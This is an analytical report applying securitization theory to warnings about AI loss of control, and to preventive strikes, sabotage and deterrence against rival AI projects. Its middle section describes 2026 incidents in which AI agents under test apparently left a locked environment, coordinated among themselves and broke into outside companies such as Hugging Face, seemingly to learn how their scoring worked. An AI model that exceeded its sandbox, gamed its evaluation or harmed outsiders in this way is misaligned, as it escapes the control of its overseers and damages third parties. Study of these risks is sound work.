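# Securitization of AI loss-of-control risk and its effect on preventive doctrines

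## What securitization theory claims, and what loss of control means

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept that an issue threatens survival, and to accept measures that would not be acceptable in ordinary politics. The Copenhagen School, a group of international relations scholars, developed the idea from the late 1980s onward, at first to understand Cold War Europe. Others have since applied it to migration, epidemics, climate change and computer networks, and recently to artificial intelligence. Researchers, AI companies and some officials warn that advanced AI systems could escape human control and, at worst, end human life. Securitization theorists study warnings of this form, whatever their merits.

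A government's intelligence service might report that a rival state is training an AI system that the rival's own engineers may be unable to shut down. Ministers would have to decide whether this justifies attacking the project, with a cyber operation or with bombs. They would face the technical questions of whether the report is right and how much harm an escape would do. The decision would also be political, because somebody has to describe the danger, somebody else has to agree, and both have to settle which rules they are willing to set aside.

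### How a warning becomes a securitization

The Copenhagen account starts from Ole Wæver's claim, in the 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization*, that "security" is a speech act, an utterance that does something instead of describing something, such as a bet or a promise. He argued that a state representative who calls a development a security problem claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it". *Security* (Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, 1998) developed this into a method for telling securitization apart from ordinary politics.

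The securitizing actor is the person or body that raises the alarm, in the case above perhaps a defence minister. The minister makes a securitizing move by stating that the rival's project threatens survival and that the country must act before the usual procedures have run their course. The statement names or implies a referent object, the thing that needs protection. This may be the nation, or it may be humanity, in which case theorists speak of macrosecuritization. The minister addresses an audience, those whose consent the plan requires, such as a cabinet, a legislature, allies and sometimes the voters. If they accept, the minister can take extraordinary measures, actions that ordinary rules would forbid or delay, such as an air strike without the normal legislative debate.

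Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, add the referent subject, the entity that poses the threat. This is obvious when the threat is an invading army. With loss of control, it could be either the AI system that might escape or the government building it, and much depends on which one the minister names.

An official who wants the language of security to work may find it easier to talk about a reckless or hostile rival government than about an accident. In discussing the environment, Wæver observed that security has traditionally concerned contests between wills, in which one state tries to override the sovereignty of another. Pollution fits that pattern badly because nobody intends the damage. An accidental escape of an AI system also fits it badly, since the rival's leaders presumably want to keep control of what they have built. Wæver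 did not address whether the system itself might count as a will. The expectation about officials is an inference from his theory, and confirming it would take evidence from actual speeches.

The minister has so far only attempted securitization. Stritzel (2007) quotes Buzan and Wæver's 2003 definition of securitization as a *successful* speech act, which creates a shared understanding within a political community that something is an existential threat and so enables a call for urgent and exceptional measures. If the audience is unmoved, the attempt is only a securitizing move. Failures are fairly common. The political scientists Goddard and Krebs point to Franklin Roosevelt, a gifted orator who struggled to convince a sceptical public that Germany posed an imminent threat, and to the US military, whose repeated statements that climate change endangers national security have not silenced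 those who deny it. Wæver also interprets the collapse of the East European regimes in 1989 as a failure of securitization. For decades their leaders had been able to invoke security and close ranks, but then nobody within the elite would issue the call to order. He adds that speakers stake their authority on a securitizing move and lose some of it if the move fails.

Securitization theory is unclear about what counts as acceptance by an audience. Balzacq and colleagues call the audience one of the least developed concepts in the original theory, whose founders asked only that the argument gain "enough resonance" to make emergency measures defensible. Their review distinguishes an audience's moral support from a formal mandate. In 2003 Tony Blair lacked the moral support of the British public but secured a formal mandate from Parliament, and Britain invaded Iraq. On this view, the most important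 audience is the "enabling audience", which empowers someone to act. For an attack on a foreign AI project that audience could be very small, and for a covert operation smaller still, so an opinion poll on AI risk may be poor evidence of whether a government has the consent it needs.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of American discourse, call a threat securitized when a portrayal of it has convinced people, whether or not the threat is real. George W. Bush persuaded a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein had a stock of usable weapons of mass destruction, which did not exist, while Roosevelt's public doubted a German threat that did exist. So a finding that governments have securitized AI would be no reason to believe or dismiss the warnings. Balzacq (2011), in *Securitization Theory*, argues that those who describe a threat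 should answer for the description as well as for how well they then deal with the danger, because the description shapes which means seem legitimate against it.

### Whether speeches or routines do the work

Balzacq's larger disagreement with the Copenhagen School is about how security problems come about. He calls its view "philosophical" and his own "sociological". In the philosophical view, saying "security" is like saying "I do" at a wedding, which takes effect if the right person says the right words in the right setting. Balzacq replies that a politician who speaks of threats is trying to persuade somebody, and will use metaphor, emotion, silence and sometimes lies to do it. The outcome depends on the occasion, what the listeners already believe and how much power each side has. The audience isn't fixed either, since speaker and audience shape each other.

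He also holds that practices can create a security problem even if their participants never meant to. He draws on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who thought that people act largely from dispositions acquired through their training and position. Balzacq and colleagues collect examples of such practices. Balzacq's own research on the European Union's databases for internal and external security suggested that the systems had helped turn some of the officials who use them into security professionals. Basaran showed that governments use banal laws to create airport waiting zones, which look like exceptional spaces. McDonald (2008), in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, also finds the Copenhagen framework too narrow, first in the form of act it recognises as constructing security.

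Researchers would look for the securitization of AI in different places depending on which view they follow. Those who follow the philosophical view look for a declaration and for a vote or some other sign of assent. Those who follow the sociological view would also watch for routine work, such as an intelligence agency opening a desk to track foreign laboratories or planning staff adding data centres to a list of possible targets. Neither step needs a speech about survival, and by the time a minister makes one, staff may already be maintaining a written plan for an attack. Routine work can also lead only to precautions that aren't directed at an enemy, which theorists call risk-based securitization. Balzacq concedes that his two views are ideal types and that most actual studies mix them. For covert sabotage, a search confined to public speech would probably find too little, because secrecy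 removes most of the speech.

### Whether the theory predicts anything

A second dispute matters more for a question about war. If a government attacks a rival's AI project and says it did so to prevent a loss of control, the dispute is over whether the warning about losing control caused the attack or only supplied the explanation for it.

Goddard and Krebs complain that securitization theorists present their account as causal but leave the mechanism unclear. Talk of security might stir fear, persuade through familiar images of danger, or shame potential opponents into silence, and these processes would probably fail under different conditions. Their best example is American opinion on China. Neoconservatives and some realist scholars insisted for about 25 years that conflict was inevitable, while most political discourse presented China as more of an opportunity than a threat. Their view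 eventually began to spread, but they had been making much the same argument all along, so the argument alone cannot explain the change. Goddard and Krebs also deny that invoking security overrides other political concerns, as the original theory claims. States do not devote all their resources to the problems they call existential, and politicians keep fighting over those problems after the label has been accepted.

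Curley and Herington's comparison of how Vietnam and Indonesia responded to avian flu, discussed in the review by Balzacq and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. Vietnam's government securitized the disease, largely because a centralised state could spread its message with little resistance. In Indonesia, decentralised administration repeatedly frustrated the leadership's attempts to do the same. Since both countries faced the same disease, institutions seem to explain much of the difference, although the two governments also had different incentives and told different stories. Studies that compare a success with a failure are more useful here than single cases. The literature leans heavily towards successful cases, according to the review, and these alone cannot show how often attempts at securitization fail.

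Some theorists do not accept that the theory's purpose is to predict. Vuori defends the speech-act reading against attempts to reduce it to an account of social causes, partly because it keeps responsibility with the people who speak. Floyd, in *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*, instead redefines a successful securitization as one in which someone identifies a threat, the relevant agent then changes behaviour, and the securitizing actor justifies the change by reference to that threat. She drops the requirement that an audience approve.

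Floyd's test is the easiest to apply to an attack on an AI project because it relies on things an observer can often check. Under this test, a strike would count as a successful securitization even if no legislature had heard of it beforehand. But a government could pass the test while acting from other motives. It might want to cripple a commercial competitor or stay ahead in military AI, and cite the safety of humanity because that makes the better public case. Securitization theory is therefore well supported as a description of how leaders make force acceptable. Showing that a warning made an attack more likely requires further evidence of what the same leaders would have done without it, such as records of deliberation or a comparison with similar projects they left alone.

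### Degrees of loss of control

The other half of the minister's claim is that the rival may lose control of its AI. Loss of control here means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. Official texts differ on how severe the situation must be for the term to apply. The code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, written by a group of experts, requires "no clear path to regaining control". A coding agent that wipes a company's database against explicit instructions, as one did in 2025, arguably meets the first definition but plainly does not meet the second. A bill by the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a broader definition than either, which includes any system that behaves contrary to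 its operators' instructions.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sort loss-of-control events by degree, based on their severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

- **Deviation** is a minor failure that people can contain at little or no cost. The wiped database is an example, and so is a shopping agent that bought something after its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
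- **Bounded loss of control** does great damage and is hard to contain, though containment remains possible. In one scenario from the literature an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl until people pull the machines offline.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as an event can be. Human extinction is the main example.

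Stix and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for the bounded and strict degrees. They set the minimum at about $1.4 billion in economic damage, a figure they adapted from a US assessment of national-level threats. In 2025, they knew of no real event that had reached it.

The scheme is based on little evidence. The researchers extracted 40 loss-of-control scenarios from 130 works, and only 12 had enough detail for an estimate of economic damage. Eight of those fell in the bounded range and four in the strict. All the scenarios are hypothetical, and the researchers attach no probabilities to them. They also used the same damage estimate for severity and persistence, so in practice the two criteria measure the same thing, and an escape that did little economic damage but was impossible to reverse would have no obvious place in the scheme. They acknowledge that the boundaries are inexact. The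 degrees are still useful here because a report that a rival "may lose control" could refer to any of them, including incidents that few people would consider grounds for war, such as a deleted database.

Strict loss of control matters especially in arguments about other countries' projects, because a single state could cause harm that every state would suffer. Stix and colleagues therefore conclude that nations have a self-interest in ensuring that others do not cause it. They do not discuss force in making this point, and a state could act on that interest by sharing safety methods or negotiating limits. The interest is weaker, or at least more variable, for bounded loss of control, since the damage might stay largely inside the country that caused it.

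Loss of control is different from a rival's successful use of AI. A state that directs an AI system to break into a neighbour's power grid still controls that system, and the neighbour can threaten or bargain with the state's leaders as it would over any other weapon. Stix and colleagues found that "loss of control" in American defence documents can mean that an adversary has gained control of a weapon, which blurs the distinction. The same training run may also raise both fears, because its owners might keep control of the AI and dominate everyone else, or lose control and endanger everyone, including themselves. Evidence for one fear is not evidence for the other, even when a minister raises both in the same speech.

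### Prevention, pre-emption, sabotage and deterrence

This report distinguishes four of the ministers' options. A preventive attack uses force to stop a danger expected later. For example, the government bombs a half-built data centre because it thinks its rival will train an uncontrollable system there in two years. A pre-emptive attack uses force against a danger believed to be imminent, as when the government strikes because it has learned that the rival will release such a system tomorrow. Sabotage is covert or deniable action to damage or delay a project, such as corrupting the software that runs the data centre's cooling. Deterrence is the use of a threat to discourage an action, as when the government announces that it will disable any training run above a certain size.

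These categories overlap. Prevention and pre-emption differ in timing, whereas sabotage is a method, so sabotage can be preventive. Deterrence can rest on a threat of sabotage, as it does in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal under which states would discourage one another from seeking dominance in AI. If a deterrent threat fails, the state that made it has to either back down or carry out an attack that may well be preventive.

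Of these distinctions, the one between prevention and pre-emption is the hardest to apply to AI. An imminent attack by an army has visible signs, such as troops being ordered to a border. Nobody orders a loss of control, and Stix and colleagues describe it as a creeping problem, in which it may be difficult to say when control was lost, especially in advance. A government that feared a loss of control could call almost any strike pre-emptive by arguing that the loss might come at any time, and its rival could reply with equal confidence that nothing was about to happen.

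## Who warns that AI could escape control, and who has accepted the warning

Scientists, company heads and employees have issued the best-known public warnings that AI could escape human control, and governments have mostly been their audience. Judging whether the warning has succeeded requires comparing what these speakers asked for with what ministers, legislators and voters did in response.

### The warnings from 2023 to 2026

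In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for an immediate six-month pause in the training of AI systems. It wanted to protect civilization from machine minds that might outsmart and replace people. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of the academic literature on AI and existential risk, quotes the institute's question whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Two months later the Center for AI Safety, also American, gathered signatures for a single sentence that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Signatories of the two appeals included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the company heads Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

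Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the extinction statement as threat-based macrosecuritization, because it names an existential threat to humanity and likens it to dangers that governments have met with exceptional measures. That classification seems too strong, since the signatories asked only for a "priority", which a government can grant without doing anything. The two researchers put the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, in a milder class. In Beijing in 2024, the participants warned that unsafe AI might threaten humanity's existence within a lifetime, but they recommended technical research and international governance, which the researchers interpret as an effort to manage a risk without emergency powers.

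In 2025, the Future of Life Institute collected more than 50,000 signatures for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

The warnings of 2026 focus on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. In June, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in *When AI builds itself* that full self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control. It wanted AI companies to prepare for a coordinated slowdown, but thought a slowdown would make sense only if nearly everybody observed it. Olson and Schechner, in the *Wall Street Journal*, quote its admission that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". Critics doubted that the models were as close to improving themselves as the company suggested, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic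 warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

In late July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces its text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories wrote that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that society may need to buy time to deal with the consequences. Since no company or country wants to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. As Mowshowitz points out, they did not ask anybody to slow down yet. One signatory, Micah Carroll of OpenAI, said he feared that no nation would win an international race and "we will all lose together" (Deseret News,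 2026).

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, did ask for a slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He proposed three steps:

- AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with government help where the law stands in the way.
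- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wanted to protect both society and American leadership in AI, and he thought a coordinated slowdown did not have to sacrifice that leadership. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he paired his proposal with restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

Eleven days later, Amodei and Altman, who runs OpenAI, took the warning to the United Nations Security Council. Altman told its members that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council…*). Amodei suggested that states begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted them to verify one another's commitments, adopt common tests for loss of control and notify each other of serious incidents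 (Zee News, *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’*). Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for governments to license the most advanced AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

According to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, Bengio also told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent". A government could cite the word "imminent" to call its strike on a foreign laboratory pre-emptive. But Bengio was arguing for licences, and the other speakers for evaluators, standards and time. None of them asked the Council for force, so anyone using their warnings to support an attack would have to make the case for force themselves.

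### What the incidents of 2026 add

Until the summer of 2026, people who warned of a serious loss of control had to argue mostly from hypothetical scenarios. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left a locked environment, reached the open internet and broke into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams, about 1,200 agents had exchanged techniques on an improvised message board they set up, and Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. No person had ordered the break-in, but OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test.

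The article explains the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, came to a somewhat different view in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), concluding that the attack seemed aimed primarily at finding out how the scoring program worked. Anthropic was affected as well as OpenAI. It found break-ins by its own models during evaluations that people had set up wrongly, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026).

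These incidents show that current agents can exceed their developers' limits in pursuit of a goal, cooperate in doing so and harm outsiders, and that a leading company can fail to notice. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack of 11 to 13 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the break-in public. This matters for any claim about a rival's project, because an escape might well begin in similar internal tests, with safeguards off and outsiders unaware.

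The episode does not establish that people could not get control back. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, far below the $1.4 billion at which Stix and colleagues start using the term loss of control. The episode also fits poorly into their lowest degree, deviation, because a deviation costs little or nothing to contain, and Altman said this one had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. A badly designed test gave the agents a score to raise, and the outside companies were within reach, so the agents did not need any wish to be free of human control to act as they did.

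Much of the alarm therefore rests on extrapolation. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. That would be a bounded loss of control, well short of extinction. Stuart Russell, an AI scientist at Berkeley, makes a larger claim in an interview described by Gardels in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*. He thinks there is a point after which we will lose control of AI before we can work out how to keep it, and he reports that most people he talks to believe we have passed that point. He may be right, but nobody has measured how long either would take, and we can't work that out from one break-in.

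### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Some critics think the warnings are a business strategy. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the tobacco industry, which met evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives use a new tactic of drawing attention away from present harms and towards enormous future ones. In 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act with discrimination and deepfakes in mind. Executives then began to talk about the end of civilization, and none of those who had called for a pause observed one. A few months later, Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in a speech, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed, and afterwards pushed for a weaker AI Act.

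The 2026 version of this charge concerns money. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for an initial public offering (IPO) when Amodei published his essay. A company that warns its product may soon be too powerful to control is also claiming that the product is very powerful. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the interpretations in circulation, although he prefers to take Amodei at his word.

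Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. He doubts that the executives agreed on a plan, and thinks it likelier that they noticed how well the story worked. Their failure to pause in 2023 is consistent with insincerity, but equally with Russell's explanation that they are in a race in which each company would stop only if the others did. Russell regards the executives' statements as a signal to governments to step in, and says that one of them expects no effective intervention before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl.

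The better reply is that many of the people who give the warning don't profit from it. Bengio has no AI product to sell the Security Council, and he attacked the companies in the same speech. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that he told governments not to accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race. Company heads have also asked for constraints on themselves, such as evaluators inside their offices. OpenAI wrote in a June policy paper that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules. Such statements commit the companies to little until a law exists, and large companies may expect to cope with regulation better than small ones. The objection is a good reason to discount what company heads say about the speed of progress and the right remedy, but a weak reason to dismiss the danger,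 particularly after the events of July.

Bareis and colleagues instead criticize the quality of the arguments. They searched two academic databases in September 2024, found 233 publications and kept 81 after removing duplicates and papers that did not fit. They found many bold, unsubstantiated claims, a tendency to treat AI systems as people, and little about the companies and infrastructure that such systems would depend on. Their finding deserves some weight because a government that consulted this literature before a crisis would find it thin. But they looked only at peer-reviewed papers, and they say the debate takes place largely outside peer review, so they may have missed both the best and the worst arguments. Their search also ended almost two years before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

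### Threat and risk in official documents

Two studies of official language help show how much of the warning governments have accepted. In one, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organisations and the press. They tagged passages with 30 codes, such as "militarization" or "regulation", then counted how often each code occurred and which ones occurred together. They describe a text as following a threat logic if it combined security with adversaries, urgency and military matters, and a risk logic if it focused on underlying causes, monitoring and regulation.

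The clearest contrast among the 25 texts is between a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the President and Congress, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. "Militarization" made up 10.67% of all codings in the commission's report and 1.60% in the order, while "regulation" made up 3.34% and 20.32%. The commission's report refers to China 696 times. "Militarization" made up an even larger share of codings in a Congressional Research Service report, at 43.7%. Two of the texts had no security logic.

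Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that an institution's mandate shapes how it talks about AI. This is plausible, but their comparison is partly circular, since a commission on national security could hardly have avoided discussing the military. They also found that the threat texts came mostly from Donald Trump's first term and the risk texts from Biden's, a pattern they call inconclusive. The technical organisations mostly named humanity as the thing to protect, with exceptions including an essay by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner.

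The 25 texts were hand-picked, so they cannot show how common either logic is. They also cover only one country and stop in 2024. A larger drawback for this report is that the researchers did not count loss of control separately. They applied the code "control" 659 times, and it appeared alongside "catastrophic" more often than "security" did, but the totals do not separate export controls from control over an AI system. Most importantly, acceptance depends on what audiences do, and the researchers studied only what speakers wrote.

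Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China dated 2023 to 2025. They built a network of terms for each, in which two terms are linked if they tend to occur within the same stretch of 15 words. To measure the strength of a link they used normalised pointwise mutual information. If p(x) is the share of stretches that contain the term x, and p(x,y) the share that contain both x and y, the measure is

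log [ p(x,y) / ( p(x) · p(y) ) ] ÷ −log p(x,y).

It equals 0 when two terms appear together only as often as chance would predict, and 1 when they always appear together. Guo and Zhang also calculated how many other terms each term is connected to and how influential it is, counting a term as influential if its neighbours are influential too.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
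| Most connected term | high risk (0.367) | risk (0.388) | *anquan*, safety or security (0.286) |
| Most influential term | conformity assessment (0.455) | education (0.437) | generated content (0.484) |
| Term most closely tied to "safety" | health (0.517) | robustness (0.383) | stability (0.242) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words to mean different things. EU officials treat AI as a product to certify, American officials as a system that engineers can make more reliable, and Chinese officials as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. If so, a joint declaration on "AI safety" could hide much disagreement.

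Some of these results are fragile. The strongest American association, with "robustness", probably rests on a single use of the word. Guo and Zhang count it in only 15 stretches of text, and because each stretch is 15 words long and starts one word after the last, a single use would normally be counted 15 times. "Reliability", in second place, has the same count. The European link between safety and health rests on far more text, with 715 shared stretches. Guo and Zhang also caution that policy texts may differ from enforcement.

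Guo and Zhang list the 20 terms most closely tied to safety for each government, and none of the 60 refers to losing control of AI or to human extinction. The subject may still occur elsewhere in the documents, as it does in the EU's code of practice, but it was not what officials usually had in mind when they wrote about safety before 2026. Guo and Zhang assume that governments have securitized AI, but the certificates, filings and sector rules they found look much more like ordinary administration.

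### Which audiences have accepted the warning

The White House knew about the incidents and still rejected the warning. On 13 September, a day after Amodei's essay, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down, and he replied "Whoever wins AI wins", according to Common Dreams. He went on to speak of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and Vice President JD Vance called the companies' pleas for regulation a Trojan horse. Vance's remark is an official's version of the industry-interest objection, and it shows how suspicion of a speaker can defeat a securitizing move whatever the evidence. At the United Nations, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Arab News. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or set up new global governance, Borenstein and Peltz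 reported.

Six days after Kratsios spoke, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. In early October Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (Gizmodo, 2026). The accord concedes little to the people who gave the warning, because nobody can enforce it. The appointment could matter more if Balzacq is right about routine work, because an intelligence chief's staff routinely watch foreign powers.

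The same administration had already taken what look like extraordinary measures against AI models. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Anthropic suspended both models entirely for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another, according to Fortune (2026), which described the restrictions as having "few rules or transparency". But officials acted because of what the models could do and who might use them, and keeping foreigners away from a model does nothing to stop it from escaping its developers' control. This evidence suggests that the White House had accepted AI as a matter of national security but not the warning about loss of control.

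Congress has given mixed signals. Fear of losing a race led a commission that advises it on China to recommend in 2024 a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to accelerate general AI. The bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal shows that at least some legislators take loss of control seriously. By the end of 2026, those who warn about loss of control were arguing over what a bill should contain. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed five elements of a possible federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including compulsory risk assessments, audits and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and he reported that Anthropic had begun to work with embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz replied on 2 December, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier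 Essay*, that even Anthropic's best practices were "woefully inadequate".

European governments have been more receptive. The British Foreign Secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that the company heads could not be ignored "because they are right", and promised to make the control of AI central to Britain's G20 presidency. He wants a single set of global standards. In the EU, von der Leyen has repeated the extinction warning, and the Commission appointed Bengio to chair one of the groups that drafted its code of practice. Loss of control has entered European policy through that code, which includes it among the risks for companies to assess and manage.

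China's position is harder to establish. Its representative told the Security Council in 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway horse", which sounds like a warning about control. But in the texts that Guo and Zhang studied, *anquan* appears alongside stability, testing, grading and registration, and the influential terms concern the content that AI services produce. Chinese officials who warn about runaway AI may therefore mean chatbots that spread forbidden opinions. The state-run *Global Times* dismissed Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. However, before Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the two governments had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, so Beijing evidently considers some such incidents possible.

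The 50,000 signatures of 2025 show that the warning has reached the public well beyond the laboratories. They are poor evidence of general opinion, because a petition doesn't record the people who disagree with it. An opinion article in Deseret News argues that the calls before the employees' letter had not made "the slightest difference". That is close to true of Washington before the summer of 2026, but too harsh given the European code.

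### Whether loss of control has been securitized

No government discussed here has publicly treated loss of control as a threat to survival that justifies extraordinary measures, so by the Copenhagen School's standard the securitization is incomplete. British and European officials have accepted the description of the danger but responded with standards and codes. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells observe that duties to test and report are ordinary in the pharmaceutical and aviation industries. They think a system to register, monitor and control every AI above a certain capability level would probably require securitization first. Amodei's proposed speed limit comes closer to that kind of system. So far Europe's response is risk-based securitization at most. U.S. officials have taken extraordinary measures but justified them on other grounds.

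Floyd's test gives a different result for the companies because it requires changed behaviour but not an audience's approval. Altman called the July break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. The pause meets the test, but it is an odd sort of success because OpenAI was persuading itself and needed nobody's permission to interrupt its own work.

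A warning about a rival could still be accepted. Trump and Kratsios turned down limits on American companies that would have reduced the United States' lead. Acting on a report that a Chinese laboratory was about to lose control of its AI would not require giving up any of that lead, and the report would suit an administration that already restricts AI models on grounds of national security. A president who believes that whoever wins AI wins could believe a warning about a laboratory in China even if he rejected every warning about laboratories in California. He might need almost no one else to accept the warning before ordering a covert operation.

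## Whether humanity or the nation is to be protected

A president who ordered such an operation would have to explain, at least to the few people who knew about it, whom he was protecting. He might say the United States, which makes the rival state the danger, or everyone, including the rival's own citizens, which makes the AI the danger. Some scholars of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or irreversible collapse, think the first answer leads to arms races and the second to cooperation. The political scientist Nathan Sears made a detailed historical case for this view. His evidence is weaker than it first appears, and his theory may fit AI badly.

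### Why states hold loyalty better than humanity does

Securitization theorists originally said little about dangers to the whole world. Buzan and Wæver (2009) tried to fill this gap in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*. They distinguish between individuals, a middle level of political units such as states, and the international system as a whole. The Copenhagen School had expected most securitization to happen at the middle level, because states easily portray one another as threats, while speakers who want to protect a single person or the entire planet struggle to find an audience. A minister who warns parliament about a neighbour's army is talking to people who can vote money and troops, but nobody holds an equivalent position for humanity.

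Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also draw on the same two theorists for the idea that a clearly defined rival strengthens a group's sense of who it is. Foreigners can serve as that rival for a nation, but humanity has no outsiders unless people come to see an AI system as one.

A macrosecuritization groups many smaller securitizations under one large danger, a pattern that Buzan and Wæver call a security constellation. The thing to be protected need not be humanity. During the Cold War, leaders on each side claimed to defend something larger than a country, such as the free world or socialism, against the other side. A macrosecuritization of AI loss of control would probably be harder to achieve, because the American and Chinese governments would have to treat a danger that comes from no country as more important than the threat they see in each other.

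### Sears's theory of macrosecuritization failure

In his thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, Sears tried to explain why states often fail to mobilize against threats to everyone's survival. He defended it in October 2022, according to Lecavalier (2023). A memorial page, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, reproduces the abstract.

His definition of macrosecuritization failure is quoted in full in *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024), an essay by a writer who posts as GideonF that applies the thesis to AI. Failure occurs when someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue presents it as an existential threat to humanity and offers hope of survival through extraordinary action, but states respond too weakly to reduce or neutralize the danger. This standard is stricter than the Copenhagen School's, because a government could accept the warning, declare an emergency and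 still fail by doing too little. Failure is also dangerous by definition, so the evidence has to show that talk of national security causes it.

Sears examined ten attempts to securitize a danger on humanity's behalf. Four succeeded fully or partially: nuclear non-proliferation, biological weapons, nuclear winter and the ozone hole. The failures were the international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the climate emergency, biodiversity loss and AI. He studied three in depth: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onward.

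Sears's explanation is that humanity lacks an audience, a world authority that can speak or act for it. The great powers therefore decide its fate together, and the outcome depends on whether they reach a consensus or remain rivals. In another paper, he defined a great power as a state whose own capabilities could threaten humanity's existence. Of the eight leading states he assessed on nuclear war, climate change and AI, only China, Russia and the United States met this definition.

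Two narratives compete for these governments. Under humanity securitization, speakers ask for collaboration, mutual restraint and some limits on sovereignty. Under national securitization, they ask for military strength, deterrence and a favourable balance of power. Sears thought that three variables decide which narrative prevails:

- how stable the distribution of power is between states;
- how much power domestic securitizing actors have over the state audiences they address, and what their interests are;
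- what political leaders believe about the threats they face.

When these conditions favour the national narrative, leaders fear "the Other" more than they fear the danger to everyone.

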